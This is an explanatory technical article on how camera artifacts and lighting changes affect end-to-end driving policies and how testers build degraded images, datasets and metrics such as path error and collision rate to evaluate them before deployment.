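# Robustness of end-to-end driving policies to input artifacts and changing lighting, and how to test it before deployment

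## How a camera image becomes a driving decision

An end-to-end driving policy is a learned system that maps sensor input directly to a planned path or to steering and speed commands. Most of these policies rely heavily on cameras, whose images change for many reasons unrelated to the road's path, such as a low sun, the end of a tunnel, or mud on the windshield. A policy is robust to such changes if the car still drives acceptably when they occur. Carmakers now have a practical interest in this robustness. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put AI Driver, the learned driving system of the British company Wayve, into production cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026).

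### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

In the conventional modular design, a perception module finds vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines, and a localization module places the car on a map. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning software then selects a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), this design simplifies debugging and lets engineers replace components one at a time.

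Perception modules commonly reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes, and later modules cannot recover what the boxes leave out. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A planner that receives only a list of boxes cannot use that reflection, but a network that learns to drive from whole images can learn to use it. Such a network may also come to depend on faint pixel patterns that noise or glare destroys. In the simplest end-to-end designs, engineers also have no intermediate list of objects to check when looking for the fault.

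*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "end-to-end" to any learned system whose training optimizes the whole mapping for a final driving output, even if it tracks objects or draws maps along the way. Three kinds of end-to-end system come up repeatedly in robustness research.

The smallest end-to-end driving policies are steering networks. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across an image) with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. It takes a single image from a front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters. Using the inverse avoids an infinite value on a straight road. Training minimized the mean squared difference between the network's steering command and the human driver's.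 The team had collected about 72 hours of driving data.

Multi-camera planners produce a path instead of a steering command. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents UniAD, a network that converts images from several cameras into bird's-eye-view features, a learned grid of the ground around the car. Other parts of the network track road users, map lanes, forecast motion and predict which grid cells will be occupied. The planner uses the grid to produce waypoints, and a final optimization step moves them away from cells predicted to be occupied. A bad image can therefore change UniAD's path in at least two ways, by distorting the features the planner uses or by adding a false obstacle to the occupancy forecast.

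A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds a component that outputs motion to a pretrained model of images and text. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the process through the released code of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. The model receives the four most recent images from each of four cameras, a text prompt and the car's motion over the past 1.6 seconds. A vision encoder turns small image patches into vectors, and a language decoder writes a short piece of reasoning. An action decoder then starts with a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it ten times to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The written reasoning is an incomplete record of what shaped the path, because the action decoder works from the language decoder's stored internal state, which covers the images as well as the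 text.

Current policies vary widely in size. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that outscores Alpamayo 1 and its successor 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA suggests that developers use it as a teacher to distill compact models that run on the car's computer. Developers who test the teacher's robustness would need to test the distilled model's as well.

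### From light to network input

**Windshield and lens.** Dirt, droplets and scratches block or scatter light. Bojarski and colleagues recorded glare reflecting from the road surface and scattering from the windshield when the sun was low. Scattered light brightens the darker parts of the image and lowers their contrast. Even a clean lens adds some blur, because it spreads each point of light into a small patch, whose shape is called the point spread function. Poor focus or a film of water widens the patch. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) simulate this spread to study how the size and shape of the lens opening affect the recognition of speed signs and traffic lights.

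**Exposure time and gain.** The sensor collects light for a set exposure time, and an amplifier then multiplies the signal by a factor called gain. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* describes how a longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio but raises the risk of motion blur and overexposure. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 14 centimeters in 10 milliseconds and 42 centimeters in 30. Objects near the side of the road smear most because they cross the image fastest. Raising the gain instead of the exposure time avoids this blur but amplifies the noise already in the signal.

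**Photon noise and read noise.** Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N, which is photon noise. The electronics add a further error of roughly constant size, r electrons, when they read the pixel out. The signal-to-noise ratio is then approximately

N / √(N + r²).

If the read noise r is 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, and one that collects 25 has a ratio of about 3.5. Gain can raise the second pixel to normal brightness, but its ratio stays at 3.5 or gets worse. Night images are therefore grainy as well as dark, and darkening a daytime image does not add this grain. Researchers often simulate both photon noise and read noise. *The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods* uses one sensor model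 with only Poisson noise, the statistical form of photon noise, and another that adds Gaussian and other types of noise.

**Limited dynamic range.** Each pixel can also hold only a limited number of electrons. If the limit in this example is 10,000, the pixel's usable range, from that limit down to read noise, is 2,000 to 1. Natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1, according to *Smart Cameras* (2020), so a single exposure of such a scene loses detail in the brightest areas, the darkest areas or both. A pixel that has reached its limit is saturated and returns the same maximum value whether the light was slightly or a hundred times too strong. No later processing can recover the difference.

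Automatic exposure helps with these limits but doesn't remove them. The camera's software measures the brightness of recent frames and adjusts exposure time and gain for the next ones. This works well for dusk or passing cloud, where the whole scene changes slowly, but at a tunnel exit the first bright frames arrive before the adjustment. A low sun ahead is harder still, because a shorter exposure recovers detail near the sun but loses a pedestrian in the shade to noise, and a longer one does the reverse. *A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019) demonstrates this trade-off with a backlit cardboard cutout. The short exposure captured the face drawn on the bright part but left the background dark, while the long exposure revealed the background but washed out the face. The paper's chip solved this by exposing pixels separately, for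 30 to 240 milliseconds. That suits a still scene, but a car at 50 km/h covers more than three meters in 240 milliseconds.

Cars often carry high-dynamic-range sensors, which capture a much wider range of brightness than ordinary sensors. One common method merges several exposures of different lengths. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) notes that objects that move between exposures can leave ghost images, and that motion can still blur the long exposure.

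After the sensor captures an image, a processor fills in missing colors (each pixel on a typical sensor measures only one), reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast. Strong noise reduction can erase faint texture such as worn lane paint, and sharpening can draw halos around edges. Engineers generally tune these processors for human viewers, and *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* notes that the result depends on who did the tuning. A camera software update could therefore alter a policy's input even on a clear day.

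**Compression and transmission.** If the car or the recording equipment compresses the images, the encoder discards fine detail, and at low data rates it leaves visible square blocks. A faulty data link can drop part of a frame or repeat an earlier frame. Compression can also make training images differ from live ones, if a policy learns from compressed recordings but later receives uncompressed images from the camera.

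**Resizing and normalization.** Finally, software shrinks each image and rescales its pixel values to the network's input range. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model behind Alpamayo 1, gives an example in which an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, the units that the network processes, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. If the width of that image covered a 120-degree view, one pixel would span roughly 28 centimeters at a distance of 60 meters, about the width of a traffic-light lens. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels, which suppresses fine noise but does not remove a patch of mud or a band of glare. Normalization with fixed constants, as in DAVE-2's first layer, does not correct the exposure of a dark image.

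### Why a changed image can change the driving

Training fits a network to the images in its training set but does little to constrain its output for images unlike them. When Bojarski and colleagues gave DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road, the first two layers responded mostly with noise, which the team took to mean that the network had found nothing useful. Yet the last layer of such a network computes a turning radius for every image, and that number doesn't show whether the image contained anything useful. Researchers call a mismatch between training and test conditions distribution shift. Whether a condition counts as a shift depends more on the training data than on how bad the image looks to a person. The data collected for DAVE-2 included night, tunnels and low-sun glare, so none of these was wholly new to it.

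Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tried to measure how much each kind of change harms driving performance. They trained policies under one set of conditions, then changed one factor at a time in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the car's new position. Success fell by about 31 percent when they switched from day to night, and by about the same amount when they switched from rural to urban roads. It fell by about 10 percent with different kinds of road users and about 7 percent in moderate rain. The policies were small, and the main comparison used only 14 recorded drives for training, so these figures should not be assumed to apply to a commercial system. The differences between networks are arguably more informative, because they show that the harm from a change such as nightfall evidently depends on the policy as much as on the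 change itself. Averaged over unfamiliar conditions, a convolutional network succeeded 40.4 percent of the time and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes images as patches, 57.2 percent. Policies built on large pretrained image models reached 84 to 88.5 percent, though the best of them needed more than two seconds per image.

The experiment also separates two problems that a single robustness score would combine. Artifacts and lighting shifts change how the road and traffic appear, while unfamiliar objects change the scene itself. For example, a policy can fail to handle an animal on the road even when the image is flawless, and a better camera will not fix that. Rain can cause both problems, since drops on the lens are an artifact and standing water is part of the scene.

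Deliberate attacks differ from natural disturbances such as sun and mud because an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm to a particular model. Tampuu and colleagues describe these attacks as small but carefully chosen changes to the input that cause a network to make errors, and *SoK* (2024) surveys attacks along the same chain from lens to network. Good results under natural disturbances are therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker, and a successful attack does not show that ordinary glare would cause the same failure.

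### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a researcher feeds recorded images to the policy and scores its output, often against the path that a human driver took. The policy's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated vehicle and so determines the next images. NVIDIA gives the example of a lane change, where the car in the next lane may continue along its recorded path in an open-loop replay instead of reacting. Bojarski and colleagues made a closed loop out of recordings by shifting and rotating each new frame to match the position that DAVE-2's steering would have produced. They reset the virtual car whenever it strayed more than one meter from the lane center. Open-loop tests can overstate or understate the effect of an image artifact. A flash of glare may spoil a single planned path that the policy would have corrected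 a moment later on a moving car. A steady heading error of one degree is small in a single frame, but at 50 km/h it carries an uncorrected car a meter sideways in about four seconds.

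## How degraded test images are made

To learn whether glare or darkness changes how a policy drives, a tester needs the same scene with and without it. Such pairs are rare on real roads, because by the time the light has changed, the traffic has changed too. Most researchers therefore alter a clean image in a controlled way, which is called a perturbation or, in many papers, a "corruption". A tester can apply a formula to the pixels, blend in a photograph of a dirty lens, use a neural network to repaint the image, or render the scene again in a simulator under different light. These methods differ in how much effort they take and in which properties of a real camera image they get wrong.

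### From DeepXplore to ImageNet-C

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gave an early example of a small change in lighting causing a steering error. A DAVE-2 network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore finds such images by following gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, toward images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Users can restrict the search to changes in lighting or to covered patches. The resulting images don't need labels, because a disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong. The search is close to a deliberate attack, so it proves that a harmful change in brightness exists but gives little idea of how often a car would encounter one.

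Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, worked with ordinary image edits, among them brightening, blurring, and fog and rain made with Photoshop filters. They tested three steering networks from a public contest run by the online school Udacity. Their software counted an edited image as a failure if the network broke the rule

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ is the human driver's steering angle, θ′ is the network's angle for the edited image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The rule lets a tester reuse one human answer for any number of edited copies. It also assumes that the edit leaves the correct steering unchanged, which is reasonable for a darker picture and doubtful for one rotated by 30 degrees.

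In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain like lines drawn across the picture. Real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. They argued that when a network steers wrongly on an unrealistic image, a tester can't easily tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the format that many later tests follow. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 effects to the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. They include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each effect has five severity levels, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Driving researchers still use these effects. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for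 Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes its motion blur for UniAD from imagecorruptions, a software library that provides them.

### Formulas applied to pixels

In what follows, I is a pixel's original value and I′ its new value, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The simplest perturbation changes contrast and brightness with two constants:

I′ = αI + β.

Tian and colleagues used α from 1.2 to 3.0 and β from 10 to 100 on a 0–255 pixel scale. All of these settings brighten the image, so none simulates dusk. *LIME-Eval* (2024), a study of how to evaluate software that brightens dark images, brightens test images by adding 0.1 to 0.5 to each pixel's brightness value in a color space that separates brightness from hue. It simulates underexposure separately, with a curve that darkens midtones most.

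Multiplying by an α below 1 does darken the image, but it doesn't reproduce a dark scene. Cameras store images with gamma encoding, a curve that reserves more of the available pixel values for dark tones. To a good approximation the stored value is the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Halving every stored value therefore corresponds to multiplying the light by

0.5^2.2 ≈ 0.22,

a loss of 2.2 photographic stops, where one stop is a halving of the light. Suppose a pixel collected 10,000 electrons in the original image. In a scene with 22 percent of the light it would collect about 2,200. Its photon-limited signal-to-noise ratio, √N, would fall from 100 to about 47, a factor of 2.1. Halving the stored values leaves the ratio at 100, because signal and noise shrink together. The policy receives an image as dark as dusk and as clean as noon.

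The gap is wider in the shadows. A pixel that collected 100 electrons, with a read noise of 5, has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8.9 in the original and 3.2 in the darker scene, a factor of 2.8. Halving also distorts the balance of tones. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) gives the exact curve for standard images, which is a straight line for the darkest tones and a power of 1/2.4 above them. On that curve, halving a white pixel's stored value leaves 21 percent of the light, while halving a stored value of 0.1 leaves 39 percent. No single exposure setting dims highlights that much more than shadows. Where the sky was saturated in the recording, scaling turns it a flat gray, whereas a shorter exposure might have recovered the clouds.

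A tester can avoid most of this by undoing the encoding first. *DarkQA* (2025), a test of question answering about dim indoor scenes, decodes each image to linear values, reduces the exposure and encodes it again. It makes one version without noise and one with a physical noise model, so that a researcher can tell whether darkness or grain makes a model fail. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) describes the full sequence. The software reverses the camera's processing to estimate raw sensor values and multiplies them by a factor k. It then adds photon noise, read noise and rounding error, and reapplies white balance, color conversion and gamma. *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs* (2022) starts from real raw images taken by day with smartphone cameras, so it doesn't need to reverse any processing. Testers can't do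 the same with driving datasets that keep only processed images.

Even careful darkening of a daytime image leaves the noon sun's shadows in place and does not turn on any headlights. The result is also limited by what the original camera recorded. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that in real darkness some detail "was never captured, rather than merely hidden by a gamma curve", so a darkened daytime image can retain detail that a night camera would have lost.

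Noise has two common formulas. Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel:

I′ = I + n, with n drawn from N(0, σ²).

Photon noise, which many papers call shot noise, replaces each pixel with a random count:

I′ = Poisson(cI) / c,

where c is the number of photons that a fully white pixel would collect. A value of c = 12 gives even a white pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 3.5.

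For raw sensor values, the photon formula is more physically realistic than plain Gaussian noise. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) gives the noise variance as λ₁x + λ₂, where x is the signal, λ₁ sets the photon noise and λ₂ the read noise. Gamma encoding then compresses the bright tones along with their noise. In the stored image, photon noise is therefore almost equally strong everywhere, only about 23 percent stronger at one percent of full light than at full light. Plain Gaussian noise imitates that fairly well. Applying the photon formula directly to stored values makes a bright sky grainier than the shadows, when the shadows should be grainier. Neither shortcut reproduces the extra grain that read noise causes in the darkest areas, or the blotches that form when a camera's processor spreads noise over neighboring pixels.

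Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbors along a line:

I′(x) = (1/L) · [I(x) + I(x − u) + … + I(x − (L − 1)u)],

where x is the pixel's position, u is a step of one pixel in the direction of motion and L is the length of the blur. This smears the whole image equally, which is about right when a bump tilts the camera. Forward motion behaves differently. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a point X meters to the side and Z meters ahead smears by roughly fXs/Z² pixels while the car moves s meters. Take f = 1,000, X = 3 and s = 0.42, as for a 30-millisecond exposure at 50 km/h. A signpost 10 meters ahead smears across about 12 pixels, and one 40 meters ahead across less than one. A uniform 12-pixel blur would erase distant traffic lights that a real camera would have recorded sharply. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, handle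 this by turning the image into a cloud of points with known distances, moving a virtual camera through it and averaging the views. Another network fills in the gaps that open up behind objects.

Fog also depends on distance. It removes part of the light coming from an object and adds light that the droplets scatter toward the camera. Kar and colleagues use the standard model,

I′ = I·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

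where d is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog itself and β sets its density (this β has nothing to do with the brightness constant above). If β is 0.03 per meter, 74 percent of an object's light gets through from 10 meters away, 22 percent from 50 meters and 5 percent from 100. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, so it can hide the car in front as thoroughly as the horizon. The better formula needs a distance for every pixel. For photographs without one, Kar and colleagues let a network estimate it, and any error in the estimate puts the fog in the wrong place.

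Glare adds light from a bright source to the pixels around it:

I′(x) = min(1, I(x) + Σ Eₖ · P(x − xₖ)),

where Eₖ is the strength of source k, xₖ is its position in the image, and P is the point spread function of the lens and windshield. The minimum represents saturation. Suppose a lane marking has a value of 0.6 and the asphalt 0.2, a contrast of (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A veil of 0.4 raises them to 1.0 and 0.6 and cuts the contrast to 0.25. Any stronger veil leaves the marking at 1.0 while the asphalt keeps rising, until the two are the same. Like the fog formula, this one describes light and should run on decoded values.

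Drivers often face a low sun, but the standard collections rarely include glare. ImageNet-C leaves it out, and *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) lists it among possible extensions of its 20 video perturbations. Glare is difficult to add partly because the tester cannot tell from a recording how strong the source was. The sun and a white van can both have a stored value of 1, so the tester has to choose E.

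### Overlays, neural networks and simulators

Dirt is hard to write as a formula, but a tester can photograph it. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, used ready-made transparent overlays captured from a real camera, showing fingerprints, handprints, frost and two amounts of mud. For most of them they used alpha compositing,

I′ = (1 − a)·I + a·O,

where O is the overlay's value at a pixel and a is its opacity there. They simply added the handprints to the image, which imitates a greasy film that scatters light. The shapes and textures are those of actual dirt, and every test image can carry exactly the same smear. The light on the dirt, however, stays as it was when the photographer captured it. An added handprint contributes as much brightness in a tunnel as at noon, while a real one would nearly vanish in the tunnel and flare when the car drove out. Drops of water also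 bend light from other parts of the scene, which neither way of blending reproduces.

Adding falling snow and snow-covered trees requires changes throughout the image. Zhang and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained it on Udacity's clear-weather footage and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube. It learned to turn clear roads into snowy or rainy ones without paired images of the same road in both conditions. In one snowy example, it also darkened the sky and rendered the light in front of the car. However, the tester cannot set the rainfall in millimeters per hour, and nothing guarantees that the network leaves the lane lines where they were. If a line moves, the correct steering changes and the comparison with the original image is no longer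 fair. Zhang and colleagues judged realism mainly by comparing examples with the YouTube frames by eye. They had also removed frames in which wipers crossed the windshield, so the training data for rain lacked a regular part of a driver's view in the rain.

A simulator can change the light in the scene itself. Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered copy of five real drives, provides each of its 21,260 frames in clear weather, fog, rain, overcast, morning and sunset conditions, with the same traffic in the same places. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, changed the sky and the strength of the illumination in Udacity's driving simulator to add four lighting conditions, named, from lightest to darkest, dawn, moonshine, starry and dark/overcast. Kar and colleagues place new lamps in three-dimensional models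 of indoor scenes, where the objects then cast proper shadows. Oei and colleagues think editing a finished image cannot reproduce colored or moving light, so a tester needs a scene model to simulate a low sun between buildings. Simulators usually lack a realistic camera, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce the noise and wear of real sensors. The simulator's artificial look can also affect a policy trained on real video, so a tester should measure that effect in clear daylight before attributing failures to darkness.

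### Real footage as the comparison

Recordings made in bad conditions can combine grain, blur and headlights without anyone having to choose the proportions. For example, the dataset DRIVE-C, which Aher (2026) built from dashboard-view video, includes three real night drives through a city, typically filmed with an exposure of 1/40 second and a high gain (ISO 1600).

Real night recordings have no matching daytime recordings with the same cars in the same places. A tester can compare average results by night and by day, but not results for the same scene, and part of the average difference may come from the traffic. Tian and colleagues also call manual collection prohibitively expensive as the number of conditions grows. Real footage can be affected by selection too. Aher adjusted the camera between sessions to reduce blur and clipped highlights, which is sensible for a clean starting point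 but removes some of the worst images.

One result in DRIVE-C suggests that synthetic and real degradation can differ. Aher ran a network that rates the health of a camera image from 0 to 1. It scored two of the untouched night clips at 0.15 and 0.18, lower than many deliberately degraded clips, and classified their problem as vignetting, a darkening toward the corners.

### The contents of PerturbationDrive and DRIVE-C

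Lambertenghi and colleagues assembled the broadest collection of image perturbations for driving tests. They narrowed 2,943 literature search results to 20 relevant sources and found 38 perturbations in eight categories. Their open-source library, PerturbationDrive, applies perturbations to recorded images or to a simulator's camera feed while a policy drives.

| Category | Perturbations found | Left out of the tests |
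|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson (photon), impulse, JPEG artifacts, speckle | None |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion, zoom, Gaussian, low-pass filter | Zoom blur |
| Weather | Frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast | None |
| Distortion | Elastic, pixelate, sample pairing, sharpen | None |
| Affine transformations | Shear, scale, translate, rotate, reflect | Shear, rotate, reflect |
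| Graphic patterns | Splatter, dotted lines, zigzag, edge overlay, cutout | None |
| Color and tone | False color, phase scrambling, histogram equalization, white balance, grayscale, saturation, posterize | None |
| Generative | Cycle-consistent translation, style transfer | Both |

They kept 32 of the 38. A rotated or mirrored road can change what the correct steering is, and in their judgment style transfer produced unrealistic colors and textures. Zoom blur was too slow for a simulator running at 30 frames per second. Several of those that remain, such as false color, zigzag lines and phase scrambling, resemble nothing that a working car camera produces, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say themselves that many of the 32 are not naturalistic. Glare is missing altogether. An average over the whole library therefore gives as much weight to swapped color channels as to fog, and readers concerned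 with sun and dirt should look at the results for individual perturbations. (What happened when policies drove with these perturbations is a matter for the simulation results.)

DRIVE-C is smaller, and its degradations are closer to the faults of a car camera. Aher recorded the source video in Michigan in April 2026 and cut it into ten clips of 128 frames, each a little over four seconds long. Applying twelve perturbations at five severity levels to each clip produces 600 degraded clips. The weather perturbations are fog, rain, snow and glare; the optical ones are motion blur, defocus, lens occlusion and low light; and the sensor ones are sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression. Low light and underexposure are separate because only low light includes amplified noise, so a tester can at least see whether a policy reacts differently to the two. Every degraded clip is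 aligned pixel for pixel with its clean original, and a metadata file lists the settings that produced it.

The dataset has gaps that matter for driving. Six of the ten clips show city streets, only one shows a freeway, and none includes a tunnel. The metadata contains no steering angles or driven paths, so a tester can measure how much a policy's output differs between the clean and degraded clips, but not whether either output was right.

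### What a severity level measures

Each author sets severity levels 1 to 5 differently, so the levels are not a common scale. Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last readable setting as the maximum and divided the range below it into five equal steps. Aher assigned the levels the values 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, which each perturbation's own formula takes as input. Aher's health index falls steadily from level 1 to level 5 for all twelve perturbations, but the software computes the index from the severity value, so the decline does not confirm that the levels are well spaced.

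Level 3 blur and level 3 fog can't be compared directly, because blur is measured in pixels and fog in density per meter. Because their perturbations differed in difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older image classifier. This makes scores easier to average, but the result then depends on which perturbations caused AlexNet the most errors. Other researchers match perturbations by how much they change the picture. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Kar and colleagues set the levels of their blur so that its average SSIM matched that of ImageNet-C's blur at each level. Oei and colleagues used an SSIM threshold of 0.7 for most of their perturbations but had to lower it to 0.2 for noise, because noise reduces SSIM much more than blur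 of similar visible strength does. They checked their choices in a study with human viewers.

Images that look similarly degraded can represent different levels of danger. Fog with a β of 0.03 hides most of what lies beyond 100 meters, which is a nuisance in town but a serious hazard on a motorway. Assuming one second to react and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 meters to stop from 50 km/h and about 129 meters from 130 km/h.

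Even within one perturbation, equal steps on the severity scale may not have equal effects. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests a vision-language driving model on images darkened to three levels. The average error of its planned path was 0.39 meters on clean images, 0.39 and 0.40 meters at the easy and middle levels, and 0.91 meters at the hard level. An average over the three levels would hide that the model tolerated moderate darkening with almost no added error and reached its limit somewhere between the middle and hard levels. That limit is more useful than the average for deciding where a car may drive, but only if the tester can express it in stops of light, meters of visibility or pixels of blur.

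If fog or saturation is strong enough to remove a pedestrian from the image, neither a network nor a person can recover the pedestrian from that frame. A wrong path is then weak evidence of how well the policy reads images, but it may still reveal poor driving, because a careful driver who cannot see slows down. DeepTest's rule cannot detect a failure to slow down, because it checks only whether the steering stayed the same. A policy that holds its lane at full speed through an opaque white image would pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues' readability limit keeps most such images out of the test, which makes failures easier to interpret but leaves the policy's behavior in near-blindness untested.

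### Continuity between frames and cameras

Many perturbations were designed for single photographs, but a car's cameras record video. If software draws new raindrops or a new patch of frost for every frame, the pattern flickers 30 times a second, whereas real frost stays in place and real drops slide. A policy that combines several frames, as Alpamayo 1 does, may appear more robust than it is because it averages out the random flicker, or less robust because it reacts to flicker that no real lens would produce.

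Oei and colleagues made effects continuous between frames only where needed. Their frost and spatter persist from frame to frame, and their snowflakes and raindrops follow paths through three-dimensional space, while noise is independent in each frame. For pairs of cameras, they varied the frost between the left and right lens but applied the same brightness changes to both. Tests of multi-camera planners need a similar distinction, since nightfall darkens every view while mud or a low sun may spoil only one. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) uses a simpler approach in the driving simulator CARLA, keeping one randomly chosen camera perturbation on for an entire route. That suits a dirty lens but not a tunnel exit, where the sudden change is what makes driving difficult.

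### The case for crude perturbations

The most obvious reason researchers still use simple formulas, despite these faults, is efficiency. Zhang and colleagues, who raised the realism objection, granted that DeepTest finds errors quickly and with few resources. Most of PerturbationDrive's effects take less than 10 milliseconds per image on a consumer processor, which is fast enough to perturb a simulator's camera feed as the policy drives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies this approach to a real vehicle.

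A formula also makes tests repeatable, because two laboratories with the same clean images, settings and random seed can produce the same test, and a developer can rerun it after every change to the policy. Nobody can reproduce natural outdoor lighting that exactly. Most important, a formula changes one thing at a time. If a policy leaves its lane when an image becomes 20 percent darker and nothing else has changed, the darkening caused it, even if the image is unrealistic. With real night footage, the cause could be the grain, the headlights or the different traffic.

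This partly answers the objection that degraded test images are unrealistic. If a policy swerves when an image is mildly degraded but still readable, it has a real sensitivity that engineers can then look for in real footage. Failures under strong or strange perturbations are weaker evidence because they may never occur on a road. Passing a test with uniform fog and noiseless darkness does not show that a policy can handle real fog and darkness. There is some evidence that results from synthetic tests carry over to more realistic conditions. Kar and colleagues found that the weaknesses exposed by their distance-aware perturbations correlated well with those exposed by photorealistic rendering, and Oei and colleagues report that their results indicate robustness in real conditions. However, both studies tested networks that estimate things like distance or motion, not driving policies.

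More realistic degradations need not take much more computation either. Kar and colleagues' distance-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for 128 small images, against 0.54 seconds for the uniform version. Decoding gamma before dimming an image adds only a few simple operations per pixel. A reasonable practice is to screen a policy with many fast perturbations, repeat the informative ones in a more physically realistic form, and then check a few against real recordings.

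Tests that isolate one factor miss combinations. Each DRIVE-C clip has a single perturbation, but rain usually also puts drops on the lens, and darkness leads to longer exposures and more blur. Aher suggests running the generation scripts with several perturbations at once. These should follow the order in which they affect a real camera's image, with fog first, then lens blur, sensor noise and compression. If the software adds noise before blur, the blur smooths away the grain that the test was meant to include.

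## Measuring how far a plan degrades on recorded drives

The simplest robustness test replays a recorded drive to a policy twice, once with clean images and once with perturbed ones, and compares the planned paths. It needs neither a car nor a simulator, and testers can run many policies on the same scenes.

The hard part is deciding what the policy should have planned. The human driver's path was recorded in the original conditions, and nobody knows how that driver would have driven in the added fog. Most tests still use the original path, traffic and map as the standard. Like DeepTest's steering rule, this standard is valid only if the correct answer stays the same, which it doesn't when a careful driver would slow down.

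Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h and fog cuts visibility to 20 meters. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop within 20 meters only if it is going about 40 km/h or slower. If it slows gently to 40 km/h, at 1 m/s², it will fall behind the human driver, who stayed at 50 km/h in the recording, by half a meter after one second, 2 meters after two and about 4.5 meters after three. A test that measures distance from the recorded path would count this gap as error and give a perfect score to a policy that stayed at 50 km/h.

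### Path error and collision rate

Path error, which many papers call L2 error, is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's. With positions compared after one, two and three seconds, it is

(‖X₁ − H₁‖ + ‖X₂ − H₂‖ + ‖X₃ − H₃‖) / 3,

where Xₜ is the planned position after t seconds and Hₜ is the human's. The careful car in the fog has a path error of about 2.3 meters.

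The collision rate is the share of plans in which the car's outline overlaps another road user's recorded position at the same moment. It allows for more than one good plan, but the recorded traffic cannot react to the plan. The road users included also vary. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) re-scored two published planners, counting collisions with vehicles and pedestrians for one and with vehicles only for the other, because the original papers had not specified which road users counted.

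Path error and collision rate can move in opposite directions. *RoCA* (2025) reports a test of a planner called SparseDrive on darkened images. Further training on such images, with the human paths as a guide, reduced the path error from 0.577 to 0.547 meters but raised the collision rate from 0.145 to 0.228 percent. On a validation set the size of nuScenes's, about 6,000 frames, that increase would amount to about five frames and could easily be chance. With motion blur instead of darkening, further training improved both measures.

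Vision-language-action models raise a further problem, because a model that writes its path as text sometimes writes something that is not a path. If the tester leaves those frames out, the model benefits from its worst failures. *RoboDriveVLM* introduces a benchmark, RoboDriveBench, that adds a penalty for them:

(path error on perturbed images / path error on clean images) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs).

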